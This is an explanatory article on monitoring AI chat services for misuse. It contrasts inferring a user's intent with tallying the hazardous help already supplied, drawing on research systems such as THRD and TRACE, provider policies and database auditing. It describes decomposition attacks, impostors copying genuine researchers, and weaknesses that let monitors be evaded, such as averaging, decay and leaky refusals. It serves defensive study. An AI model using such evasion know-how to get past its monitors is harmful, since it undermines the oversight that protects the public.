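# Tracking cumulative capability uplift versus inferring user intent in AI misuse monitoring

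## Why monitors look at a user's whole history, and the two things they can measure

Misuse monitoring means checking what people ask an AI system and what it answers for signs that someone is using it to do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), do much of this checking with software because there is too much traffic for people to read it all. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, lists monitoring as one of five safeguards, along with filtering the training data, further training the model, controlling who gets access, and evaluating the model before release. Monitoring matters because a model's trained refusals are brittle. *Towards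 a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the monitor as a second layer, a separate system that reads the interaction and can stop it when the model's own training fails.

The simplest monitors judge one request or one conversation at a time. Aggregate monitoring, which many researchers call "stateful" monitoring, looks at many requests and answers together to judge a user, a project or a group of agents (AI programs that act over many steps). A provider can use this history to try to work out what the user intends, or to keep count of the dangerous knowledge and help the user has already received. These two approaches can give different results even in ordinary cases.

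### What a filter for single requests does

The standard tool is a classifier, a small AI model that reads a piece of text and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers some action. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such filter. The company writes rules for what is allowed in biology, develops training data from them and trains the classifier on that data. When a request triggers the classifier, the system sends it to a model with weaker biology skills. Anthropic deliberately set a very cautious boundary. At launch the filter blocked almost every biology question, and an update in August 2026 cut diverted requests by about 85% in the company's testing.

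A filter of this kind can check the answer as well as the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, also from Anthropic, that scores the prompt and then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, using the conversation so far as context. A first stage that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate stage. The finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks, no single method obtained all eight forbidden answers in the detail an unguarded model would give.

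These filters can be good at judging the text they are given, but they have no memory. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a defence stateless when it decides from the current request alone. A filter that also reads the rest of the conversation has more context, but loses it when the user starts a new conversation.

### Harm that arrives in pieces

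Decomposition means splitting a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Pramod and colleagues define it as a series of requests that together are enough to accomplish a harmful goal, when no single request is enough by itself.

Users can piece together a forbidden answer from permitted ones because of how knowledge is structured, and the quality of the filter has little to do with it. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argued that knowledge is compositional (built from smaller pieces) and dual-use (useful for both beneficial and harmful ends). Censoring particular answers therefore cannot guarantee that nobody will work them out from permitted ones. They added that any proper defence will make the system less useful to harmless users.

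Sun and colleagues show how a tradeoff arises when harmless people also ask for each piece of an attacker's project. The attacker and the ordinary user send the same words, so a filter that has only those words must treat them alike. Blocking the request denies the ordinary user an answer, while allowing it may give the attacker a piece the project needs. A more accurate classifier does not help, because the request does not contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

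*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a published threat report in which people seeking remote jobs under false identities asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Honest job-seekers often ask for both, so the provider had to reason over many sequences of requests to find the fraud.

Brown and colleagues open their paper with the case of a serving US Army soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025. He shot himself just before the blast, which caused minor injuries to seven people. Police later found that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. According to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), he had looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether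 fireworks were legal in Arizona. The question about fireworks could also have come from someone planning a holiday. Brown and colleagues stress that he did not ask outright how to build a bomb.

ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) reported that the suspect also asked about explosives and what would set off certain types, and a good filter for single requests might have caught some of those questions. Tom's Hardware described a long list of questions over about one hour, so a monitor would not have needed months of history to review them together. He may not have split up his questions to evade a filter, since people who are planning something tend to ask about one thing after another. Experts in Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed over whether ChatGPT's role should cause concern. The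 suspect was a Green Beret who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, and he may already have known a fair amount.

### Intent and capability

That disagreement is partly about which quantity to measure. A monitor that looks at the Las Vegas questions together could infer something about what the man wanted, and could also determine what help he had received.

An intent estimate is the monitor's probability that a user is pursuing a harmful goal, and it can rise or fall with each new piece of evidence. A capability tally is a running record of the hazardous knowledge or help already supplied to a user, regardless of the purpose the user gives. In its simplest form, the tally only grows, because nobody can take an answer back.

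Researchers have built on both ideas. *TwinGate* (2026), a defence against decomposition, is designed to identify intent across requests. Sun and colleagues use what they call a capability ledger, which records the pieces of functionality provided by each answer the service releases. The attack succeeds once the ledger holds every piece the harmful task requires. *THRD* (2026), a defence for long conversations, has one component that judges whether the course of the conversation shows malicious intent and another that evaluates each answer after the model has given it.

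Company rules can show the same split. OpenAI has announced a rule based on intent, under which ChatGPT may respond more cautiously, even to questions that look innocent, when a user's recent conversations contain signs of possible violence, as the Italian outlet TecnoAndroid reported in *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. For teenagers, the company also restricted practical information about weapons "even when there's no sign of violent intent", according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. That restriction depends on what the answer contains, as a capability tally would, but it involves no running total.

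Three simple events show how far apart the two measures can move.

When a user asks for something plainly forbidden and the system refuses, the attempt is evidence about intent, sometimes strong evidence. It adds nothing to the tally of capability uplift because the user received no answer. Sun and colleagues likewise don't count a blocked answer as part of the attacker's store. A refusal does teach the user a little about where the filter's boundary lies, which helps someone who is probing the filter but is not hazardous knowledge.

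A user who writes that they want to hurt people gives the monitor a strong reason to raise its intent estimate, even if they ask for nothing. The uplift tally doesn't change, because the user learned nothing by writing the message. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a Florida woman faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. A charge is not a conviction, and people voice violent ideas that they never act on, so even a frank statement doesn't make the intent estimate certain.

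When someone with a good reason asks a hazardous question and gets a complete reply, the tally of uplift rises by everything the reply contains. Any evidence about the person's intent comes from the request, not the reply, and that evidence is weak if harmless people often send the same request. To test defences on this difficulty, Sun and colleagues assembled 11,393 harmless requests for the same 365 pieces of functionality that their 91 forbidden tasks require.

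### Uplift, and the numbers that describe a monitor

A tally that counted every fact about chemistry or computing would fill up within days for any student, so it needs a way to identify the answers that matter. The usual approach is to measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm compared with what they could do without the AI system. This baseline includes their own knowledge, the open literature and other available tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should measure uplift directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only search engines and other ordinary resources.

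Companies use similar language. A safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes the phrase "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, so its definition covers past events. The baseline also varies. Brown and colleagues compare a strong, guarded model with a weak, unguarded one that an attacker could run at home, but a search engine could also be the baseline. By almost any of these standards, the answer about Arizona's fireworks law provided next to no uplift because the law is public, so its value to a monitor, if any, was as a clue to intent.

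Dual-use knowledge makes both measures hard to apply. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they hope to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. In such cases the hazardous step is part of the beneficial work, so a monitor cannot distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones by topic.

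Tests of monitors typically report the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless users or conversations flagged, and recall, which is the share of harmful ones flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging tends to raise both, so a recall figure means little without its false-positive rate. Because misuse is rare in real traffic, small differences in the false-positive rate matter a great deal. Among a million harmless conversations, a rate of 0.05% produces 500 false alarms and a rate of 10% produces 100,000. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, while *TwinGate* calls a rival monitor practically unusable because its rate exceeds 10%. A monitor with high recall under Pramod and colleagues' limit may still be far from ready for use with the general public.

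AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking, so it doesn't depend on where the operator sets the threshold or how rare misuse is. Brown and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.60 when an off-the-shelf filter scored the pieces of split-up tasks one by one.

### A project in five parts

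An invented case makes the two measures easier to compare and avoids dangerous detail. Suppose a harmful project has five parts and fails if any one is missing. Parts 1 to 3 are in textbooks. Parts 4 and 5 are hard to find, even with a careful search. No part does harm by itself, and each has legitimate uses.

Suppose three people use the same AI system, each spreading their requests over several conversations. A student asks for parts 1 to 3 and has no interest in the rest. A vaccine researcher asks for all five parts because the work requires them, much as making live vaccines requires growing a pathogen. An impostor who claims to be a vaccine researcher also asks for all five, but intends to carry out the harmful project. Suppose too that the provider can tell which requests come from the same person, though in practice it often cannot.

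Some real users behave like the impostor. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors exploit the ambiguity of biology to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes the company as saying they use this ambiguity for "plausible deniability". A careful enough impostor will send the same five requests as the researcher, with the same explanation.

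## How a monitor estimates a user's intent

A monitor that estimates intent looks for the traces a less careful impostor leaves. It starts with an estimate of how common malicious users are, adjusts that estimate as evidence about the user comes in, and acts when the result crosses a threshold. Many published systems skip the explicit arithmetic and have a language model read the conversation and give a verdict. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows how much weight a piece of evidence should get, if any.

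### What counts as evidence

A user's stated purpose is the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to invent. Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, therefore treat any role or permission that a user claims as unverified. Their system blocks someone who poses as the model's developer to get restrictions lifted. It does not block someone for an ordinary claim to be a nurse, because a rule against unprovable claims would also shut out real nurses.

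The user's questions are harder to fake, because the user has to ask for what the project needs. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 cues for a monitor to look for across a conversation. Several concern the conversation's direction, such as questions that narrow step by step toward something harmful, or a goal broken into innocent-looking parts. Others are signs of concealment, such as coded language or a fictional frame around a request that the model would otherwise refuse. The list also covers pressure, such as flattery and false urgency. The instructions tell the monitor not to mark a cue just because the topic is sensitive.

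Providers can also use what they know about the account to estimate intent. OpenAI runs extra checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests, depending on the request and recent account activity. It has notified some users that their conversations have "multiple flags".

The value of a clue can change over time. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how they organise an operation (orchestration) rather than in technical skill. A monitor that still treats clumsy technique as a sign of low risk is therefore out of date.

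### Turning evidence into odds

The odds that a user is malicious are the probability that the user is malicious divided by the probability that the user is harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the user is malicious, divided by its probability if the user is not. Suppose 2% of malicious users and 1% of harmless users make a certain remark. The ratio is 2, so the remark doubles the odds that the user is malicious. A ratio below 1 lowers those odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

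When a monitor has several pieces of evidence, it multiplies the ratios or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. In the sequential probability ratio test, statisticians collect evidence until this sum reaches an upper or lower limit. They set the limits according to how often they can tolerate each kind of error.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. Say a user asks how a particular burglar alarm works and then asks a follow-up question about it. Each question, taken alone, is ten times as common among burglars as among other people, so multiplying the two ratios makes the odds that the user is a burglar a hundred times higher. That is too high if nearly everyone who asks the first question goes on to ask the second, burglar or not, because the second question then adds almost nothing and the correct factor stays close to ten. For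 the second question, the monitor should use the ratio among people who have already asked the first.

Such dependence is common in conversations. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the sequential test to tell two language models apart by their text. It acknowledges that a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back, and that this violates the test's assumptions.

Repeated flags can mislead a monitor in the same way. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) describes a detector that assesses each round of a team task separately and labels a participant malicious only after enough suspicious rounds. A threshold of three suspicious rounds gave the best balance of errors. Waiting for repeated flags works well when false alarms are random, but it works badly for a crime novelist, who sets off the same false alarm every time for the same harmless reason.

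### Why most flagged users are harmless

Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. The odds that a random user is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. The monitor looks for a pattern that appears in 50% of malicious users and 0.05% of harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. This is very strong evidence, and it raises the odds that a user with the pattern is malicious to about 1 to 100.

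The monitor flags 50 of the 100 malicious users and misses the other 50. It also flags about 5,000 harmless users, so about 1% of the users it flags are malicious.

A second pattern, equally strong and fully independent of the first, would make the monitor's flags much more accurate. If the monitor requires both patterns, it flags 25 malicious users and two or three harmless ones, but it now misses 75 of the 100 malicious users. Independent evidence of that strength is also hard to find.

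Published tests can hide this problem because attacks make up a far larger share of them than of real traffic. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) tested a conversation-scoring formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations, so 81.5% of the conversations it flagged were attacks. The 81.5% depends on attacks making up 5.5% of the test. With the same two error rates and the invented population of 10 million, the formula would flag about 91 malicious users and 120,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flags would be correct.

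Acting against a user is worthwhile when the odds of malice exceed the harm of troubling a harmless user divided by the harm of missing a malicious one. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 1,000, so even a 1% chance of malice can justify acting. The threshold is much higher for a ban than for a mild action, which does little harm to an innocent user.

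OpenAI roughly follows this graded approach. According to its *Safety checks* page, the company may first withhold an answer while it runs further checks. *Cybersecurity checks* describes a stricter step, temporarily cutting off access once suspicious activity passes set thresholds, and acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. According to *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

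Outsiders can't easily learn how often the heavier steps are taken against the wrong person. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those figures cover every kind of rule violation, and the overturned bans don't include harmless users who never appealed.

### When two records match

A better threshold doesn't solve the problem of an impostor who copies the vaccine researcher exactly. Suppose 1,000 genuine researchers and 10 impostors have each asked for all five parts of the project and given the same explanation. The odds that a user with this record is an impostor are 1 to 100, which is higher than for a random member of the public because very few other users ask for all five parts.

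The odds do not change if impostors and researchers are equally likely to produce a given message, because the likelihood ratio between them is then 1. Another hundred such messages would still leave the odds unchanged. A larger model or an expert human reader would do no better, just as a more accurate filter cannot separate identical single requests. The provider can only treat all 1,010 people the same way, by refusing them, helping them or applying the same degree of caution to each.

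*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, shows how easily the same query can fit two motives. It pairs each query with a harmless scenario and a malicious one. For one query, the harmless scenario describes a researcher studying how memes influence online communities, and the malicious one describes someone collecting offensive memes to post where they will cause distress.

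The argument applies only to evidence of the same kind. Checking with the researcher's employer could give a ratio well above or below 1, at least until impostors obtain false credentials. An exact match is also hard to achieve, because someone who has to sound like a working virologist for six months has many chances to make a revealing mistake. But an impostor can keep the record short, and the monitor can't require a longer one without also delaying every real researcher.

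### Leaving the judgment to a language model

Nobody has a table of likelihood ratios for everything a user might type, so designers ask a language model to read the conversation and judge the user's intent. The accuracy of that judgment depends on how well the model weighs evidence.

The results so far are mixed. *BayesBench* (2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns and compared their changing beliefs with the correct ones where it could calculate them. Larger models sometimes moved to extreme views when the evidence supported a moderate one. In a test of social judgment, models that talked with a simulated user judged that user more favourably than models that only observed the same evidence. This is a reason to have a model outside the conversation do the monitoring.

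*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models updated their beliefs during long interactions with how they should have updated them. The updates were reasonably close to correct early on but became less accurate as the interaction continued. A monitor that reads months of history may have the same weakness, although the study used strategic games.

Models can also react to conversation history that contains little information about the user. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, sent eight models the same 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests after different fabricated histories. The user's purpose was the same in every version, but the models complied 57.8% of the time when the history showed the assistant refusing and 81.0% when it showed the assistant agreeing. Even agreement to an unrelated task led to more compliance than a refusal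 did. These models were deciding whether to help, and a dedicated monitor might be more consistent.

### THRD: a score from three judgments

*THRD* makes three judgments, each by prompting a language model. The first rates the risk of the current message from 1 (low) to 5. The second classifies the user's cumulative intent as safe or unsafe, after a check of the whole conversation for escalation and for earlier turns that form steps toward a harmful goal. The third assesses whether the model's latest answer may help someone do harm, and is made only in certain cases, such as when the current message looks moderately risky.

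A formula combines them:

risk = current rating + weight × history term

The history term depends on the previous turn's verdicts on intent and on the answer. Each adverse verdict contributes a fixed amount, and the formula combines the two by taking the square root of a weighted sum of their squares. The weight falls from 1 when the current message is rated 1 to a half at a rating of 3 and zero at 5. If the total has not fallen over three consecutive turns, the system adds a penalty. The model answers normally if the total is at most 2.0, answers with restrictions if it is above 2.0 but at most 3.5, and refuses if it is higher. After one refusal, the model refuses everything else in the conversation.

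Guida and colleagues describe this as a time-decayed score, but the weight given to history depends on the current message, not on elapsed time. History counts for less when the current message already looks bad, presumably because the system then needs it less to reach the right decision. The formula also doesn't keep a running total. A third turn of steady, mild concern triggers the penalty, but seven more like it don't raise the score further unless one of the judgments changes, for instance because the model that rereads the conversation detects the pattern.

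The tests used two fairly small models and attack software that adapts as the conversation goes on. Against X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan the attack together, the attacker's success rate on one standard set of harmful goals fell from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama-3-8B and from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Without the judgment of cumulative intent, the Llama rate rose to 26.1%.

The checks had a modest effect on harmless users. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama and from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen. The main cause was the rating of single messages, which was sensitive to words such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. The checks added roughly 15 to 22 seconds per turn on the test hardware, much of it spent rereading the history.

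The permanent refusal rule fits poorly with an estimate that is supposed to rise and fall, because it treats one crossing of the threshold as certainty and nothing the user says afterwards can lower the estimate. *THRD* acknowledges that the rule may be too strict for a general-purpose service. Removing it raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama from 1.6% to 5.2%, so a provider could drop the rule and keep most of the protection.

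### TRACE: two explanations side by side

Miah and colleagues wanted to stop a model from settling on one reading of a conversation too soon. Before each answer, their model writes a structured assessment that the user never sees. The model lists any manipulation cues, then makes the best case that the user is harmless and the best case that the user is malicious, and scores each case from 1 to 10. It then chooses an overall risk score from 1 to 5 based on these. Scores of 1 or 2 lead to a full answer, 3 to a limited answer, and 4 or 5 to a refusal.

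Scoring each explanation separately keeps information that a single likelihood ratio loses. The ratio is 1 whether both explanations score 8, which means the conversation strongly supports both, or both score 2, which means it barely supports either. Miah and colleagues want two high scores to lead to caution, and they took the idea from a method that intelligence analysts use to avoid fixing on a favourite theory.

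In one example, a composer asked for a melody for an erotic film. TRACE scored the harmless explanation for the request 8 and the malicious one 3, and wrote the melody. STAIR, another defence that reasons before it answers, refused because of the film's subject.

The training data contained 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example assessments, and Miah and colleagues compared a sample of them with two people's judgments. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to produce such assessments and rewarded it for correct scores and suitable answers.

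TRACE reduced the average success rate across seven kinds of attack from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for STAIR. Two of the seven were absent from the training data, and each of those succeeded about 20% of the time against TRACE. On two sets of harmless prompts, TRACE fully answered 93.3%, about the same as the unprotected model, while STAIR fully answered 53.1%.

The harmless score matters most in doubtful cases. When the malicious explanation scored 5 or 6, TRACE moved from mostly refusing to mostly answering as the harmless score rose from 2 to 8. The balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests is fragile. When Miah and colleagues simplified the reward and removed the sensitive but harmless conversations from the second stage of training, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but refusals on one harmless set rose from 7.0% to 36.7%.

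TRACE's scores are not probabilities, and they don't reflect a realistic base rate. More than half of the conversations collected for training were attacks, compared with one user in 100,000 in the example above. A malicious score of 7 may justify caution over a single answer, but it is a poor reason to ban a user.

The definitions are also hard to apply to dual-use work. One cue is a research purpose that makes a worrying request look acceptable, when the information would be equally useful to someone with harmful intent. An honest vaccine researcher who asks for part 4 of the project closely fits that description. The instructions make an exception where the research purpose is "genuinely compatible with a normal benign request", but the monitor is trying to determine whether that is the case.

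### What averaging and decay lose

Both designs work within a single conversation, and the attacks in their tests were short. In most X-Teaming attacks, *THRD* first refused by the second turn. A project that takes months is harder to monitor, and how the monitor combines old and new evidence becomes important.

Averaging is the worst way to combine the risk scores of a conversation's turns. Corll proves that if every turn has the same score, any weighted average equals that score, so twenty equally suspicious turns score no higher than one. In a worked example with a threshold of 0.7, four turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5, and the monitor doesn't flag the conversation. Corll's alternative starts from the highest single score and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of turns that look suspicious, with further additions for variety and escalation. It gives the same conversation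 a score of 0.95.

That formula suits a short, persistent attack. But it depends on the share of turns that look suspicious, so harmless turns dilute the score. If only one turn in 50 looks suspicious, persistence adds 0.009. Corll's formula also detected none of the attacks in two other collections, because those attacks used innocent wording and the formula relies on telltale phrases.

Decay, where old evidence gradually loses weight, has a similar effect. Suppose each suspicious request adds one point, points lose half their value every week, and the monitor acts when the total reaches three. Five requests in an afternoon bring the total to almost five, but the same five requests made a month apart never bring it much above one, because each point has almost fully decayed before the next is added.

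Without any decay, the slow project reaches three points after two months, but so does a hobbyist who sets off one false alarm a month. A proper odds calculation handles this better because ordinary behaviour can lower the estimate, although it should do so only slightly, since an impostor can behave ordinarily too. Some decay is also reasonable when estimating intent, because people change their minds and accounts change hands. Knowledge that a user has already received doesn't fade at the same rate.

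Guida and colleagues' system separately checks the request, the claimed role, the course of the conversation and the answer, and it blocks if any one check finds danger. Because it doesn't combine scores, harmless results on the other checks can't offset a clear warning. But false alarms add up. If four checks each go wrong independently on 1% of harmless conversations, together they block almost 4%. Guida and colleagues measured wrongful refusals only on single prompts, where the rate was 8%, so the rate over long, harmless conversations is unknown.

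Attacks written by people succeeded 14% of the time against Guida and colleagues' system and 40% of the time against a monitor modelled on *THRD*. That monitor lacked *THRD*'s check on answers, and Guida and colleagues set its constants by hand, so the comparison is weak evidence of how *THRD* itself would perform.

### What intent estimation does best

An intent estimate can rise before the user has received anything dangerous, for example after a refused request or an open threat. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. The company applies its criteria flexibly because a user may never mention the target, the means or the timing. A record of the information supplied to the user could not prompt such a notification.

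Attacks can also show signs early in a conversation. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) represents a conversation as a path through a mathematical space and uses the path's shape to predict an attack. Its predictions were better than chance from the opening turns alone. Its near-perfect scores on whole conversations came largely from counting the turns, so the early predictions are the more interesting result, though they may be far from accurate enough to act on. *THRD* stopped 18% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama at the first turn. TRACE, by contrast, gave a full answer to 97% of first turns in attacks, because those turns contained little to object to.

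A monitor that weighs intent also benefits people whose purpose is plainly good. It can let the composer have the melody and help the novelist with the burglar alarm. It could also give the vaccine researcher all five parts of the project because of a long and credible record of vaccine work, but it would give them to an impostor with the same record too.

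## How a monitor keeps a tally of hazardous capability supplied

Under a capability tally, the decision to help doesn't depend on the user's explanation. Once a user's count reaches a limit, the service stops supplying further hazardous help. The same limit applies to a vaccine researcher and to someone posing as one, so nobody has to tell them apart.

### The procedure

Someone first lists the parts that a harmful project needs. The monitor then keeps a record of which parts each user has received. When a user asks a question, the model drafts an answer and the monitor identifies the parts it contains. If those parts, added to the ones already on record, would cross the limit, the service withholds the draft and the record does not change. Otherwise, the user gets the answer and the monitor adds the new parts to the record.

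The monitor has to read the model's draft answer because a model may answer the same question with a general overview or with working instructions. The record should also list the parts supplied instead of counting answers, since a user who receives the same part twice has learned only that part.

A monitor can set the limit in two common-sense ways. An additive tally gives each part points and compares the total with a maximum. A sufficiency test checks whether the parts on record are together enough to carry out the project.

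### The five-part project in points

Suppose parts 1 to 3 of the earlier example, which are in textbooks, score 1 point each, part 4 scores 4 and part 5 scores 5. The points represent each part's uplift, which is hard to measure. The monitor withholds any answer that would take a user's total above 8.

The student asks for parts 1 to 3, which total 3 points, and stays below the limit. The researcher and the impostor each get the same three parts and then part 4, for a total of 7. Part 5 would bring each total to 12, so the service withholds it from both, leaving the vaccine work and the harmful project without their last part.

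The impostor still gets four of the five parts, including one of the two that are hard to find, and can finish the project if they can get the missing part from another source. Similarly, someone who knows the textbooks and has already got part 4 elsewhere needs to ask only for part 5. The service supplies it, because the total is only 5. Asking for the textbook parts too would have brought the total to 8, which is still within the limit.

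The main weakness of a tally is that it measures only what the service has supplied, and a user may know much more. The provider could lower the limit to 4, but then nobody would get part 5, and for that part the monitor would work just like a filter for single requests.

### Points or sufficiency

Points and sufficiency give the same result for the student, the researcher and the impostor, but different results for a user who has read the textbooks and asks only for the two hard parts.

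| User | Requests | Points, with a maximum of 8 | Sufficiency test on the record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Parts 1–3 | Gets all three (3 points) | Gets all three |
| Researcher or impostor | Parts 1–5 | Gets parts 1–4 (7 points) but not part 5 | Gets parts 1–4 but not part 5 |
| Textbook reader | Parts 4 and 5 | Gets part 4 (4 points) but not part 5 | Gets both |
| Textbook reader who got part 4 elsewhere | Part 5 | Gets it (5 points) | Gets it |

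The sufficiency test fails on the textbook reader because the record shows only two of the five parts. Entering the textbook parts on everyone's record from the start fixes this. The test then gives the same results as the limit of 8, because 8 is the highest total a user can reach without having both part 4 and part 5.

A single point total is misleading when a user's requests span several projects. A student who asks for one textbook part from each of nine unrelated projects scores 9 and reaches the limit, although no project is close to complete. Keeping a separate total for each project fixes this, but it still overcounts substitutes. A user who learns two methods of doing part 4 scores 8 for them, although the second method adds little.

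For some projects, no set of points works. Suppose a project needs either A and B together or C and D together, while A with C is useless and so is B with D. A and B must together score more than the limit, and so must C and D, so the four must total more than twice the limit. But A and C must together stay within the limit, and so must B and D, so the same four must total at most twice the limit, which is a contradiction. A sufficiency test can handle such a project by listing the combinations that work.

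Points are still useful because they can give partial credit for a vague answer, and because the total rises before the user reaches the limit, which gives the provider some warning. They also require less knowledge from the experts, who may be able to say that part 5 is more dangerous than part 1 without knowing exactly which combinations would work.

### The same problem in databases

Database designers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A hospital might let outsiders ask for totals over groups of patients while keeping each patient's figure secret. Several overlapping totals can reveal a patient's figure even if no single total does. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, describes a program called an auditor that checks each query before the database answers it. The auditor applies a sufficiency test. Regardless of the user's intentions, it refuses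 if the new answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal a secret.

One of the examples has four secret numbers, w, x, y and z. The user learns that x + y + w = 1, that y + z = 1 and that x + z = 1. If, as far as the user knows, the numbers can take any value, many solutions fit and the user can't work out any of the numbers. If the user already knows that each number is either 0 or 1, only one solution fits: w and z are 1, and x and y are 0. The third answer is therefore harmless when given to a user without that prior knowledge, but it is the closure point (the answer that makes the total sufficient) for a user who has it.

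### How a refusal can give something away

A refusal can reveal a secret if the auditor looks at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse. Suppose a user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. Answering the second question would reveal an exact value only if the largest were 5, because then all three would have to be 5. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three are 5.

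A refusal can also reveal secrets when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the secrets are numbers between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop the user from learning any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so the user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both very close to 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. An auditor that records its answers but not its refusals will miss this leak.

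Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim addressed the problem in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005) with an auditor that decides whether to refuse a query based on that query and the earlier queries and answers, without using the new query's true answer. The user could work out the decision in advance, so a refusal reveals nothing new. However, the auditor has to refuse some queries whose true answers would have been harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposed another auditor with safe refusals, for mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and other queries.

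*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2011) describes a method in which the owner of the data keeps a running estimate of how strongly the other party believes each possible value of a secret, and uses it to decide whether an answer would reveal too much. *Knowledge inference for optimizing and enforcing secure computations* (Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues) gives the example of a secret whole number from 0 to 9, with each value equally likely. The owner wants nobody to be more than 20% sure of the number, and someone asks whether it is at least 7. Answering "no" would leave seven possibilities, each about 14% likely, but "yes" would leave three, each about 33% likely, which exceeds the limit. Refusing only when the true answer is "yes" would reveal that answer, so the owner refuses in both cases.

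The guarantee assumes that the initial belief was accurate, a caveat listed in the slides *Knowledge-based Security Policies*. The slides also show how quickly exact tracking becomes impractical. In an example about dates of birth, one query split the remaining possibilities from 3 regions into 18, so the researchers switched to an approximation that errs on the side of refusing.

The same leak can occur in a chatbot when a refusal depends on the draft answer. Suppose the impostor has parts 1 to 4, knows that part 5 is one of ten methods, only one of which works, and asks about each. A monitor that reads the drafts lets through the nine answers about methods that fail, because they don't complete the project, and withholds the tenth. The impostor then knows which method works, though not how to carry it out. A monitor that followed Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's rule would refuse all ten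 questions, which would avoid the leak. But it would lose the advantage of reading the drafts and refuse many more harmless users.

### Measuring how much a user could rebuild

Some companies sell a machine-learning model's predictions, and a customer who collects enough of them can train a copy of the model. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that estimates how close each customer is to having a copy. The paper deals mainly with decision trees, which sort each case by a series of simple tests.

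The monitor trains its own copy of the model on the questions and answers that one customer has accumulated. It then measures how well the copy separates a set of labelled test cases, divides this score by the original model's score and multiplies by 100. A customer with a score of 80 has learned roughly 80% of what the model could reveal about those cases. The model's owner chooses a threshold and gets a warning when a customer passes it. The monitor can also pool the records of several customers to see what they could rebuild together.

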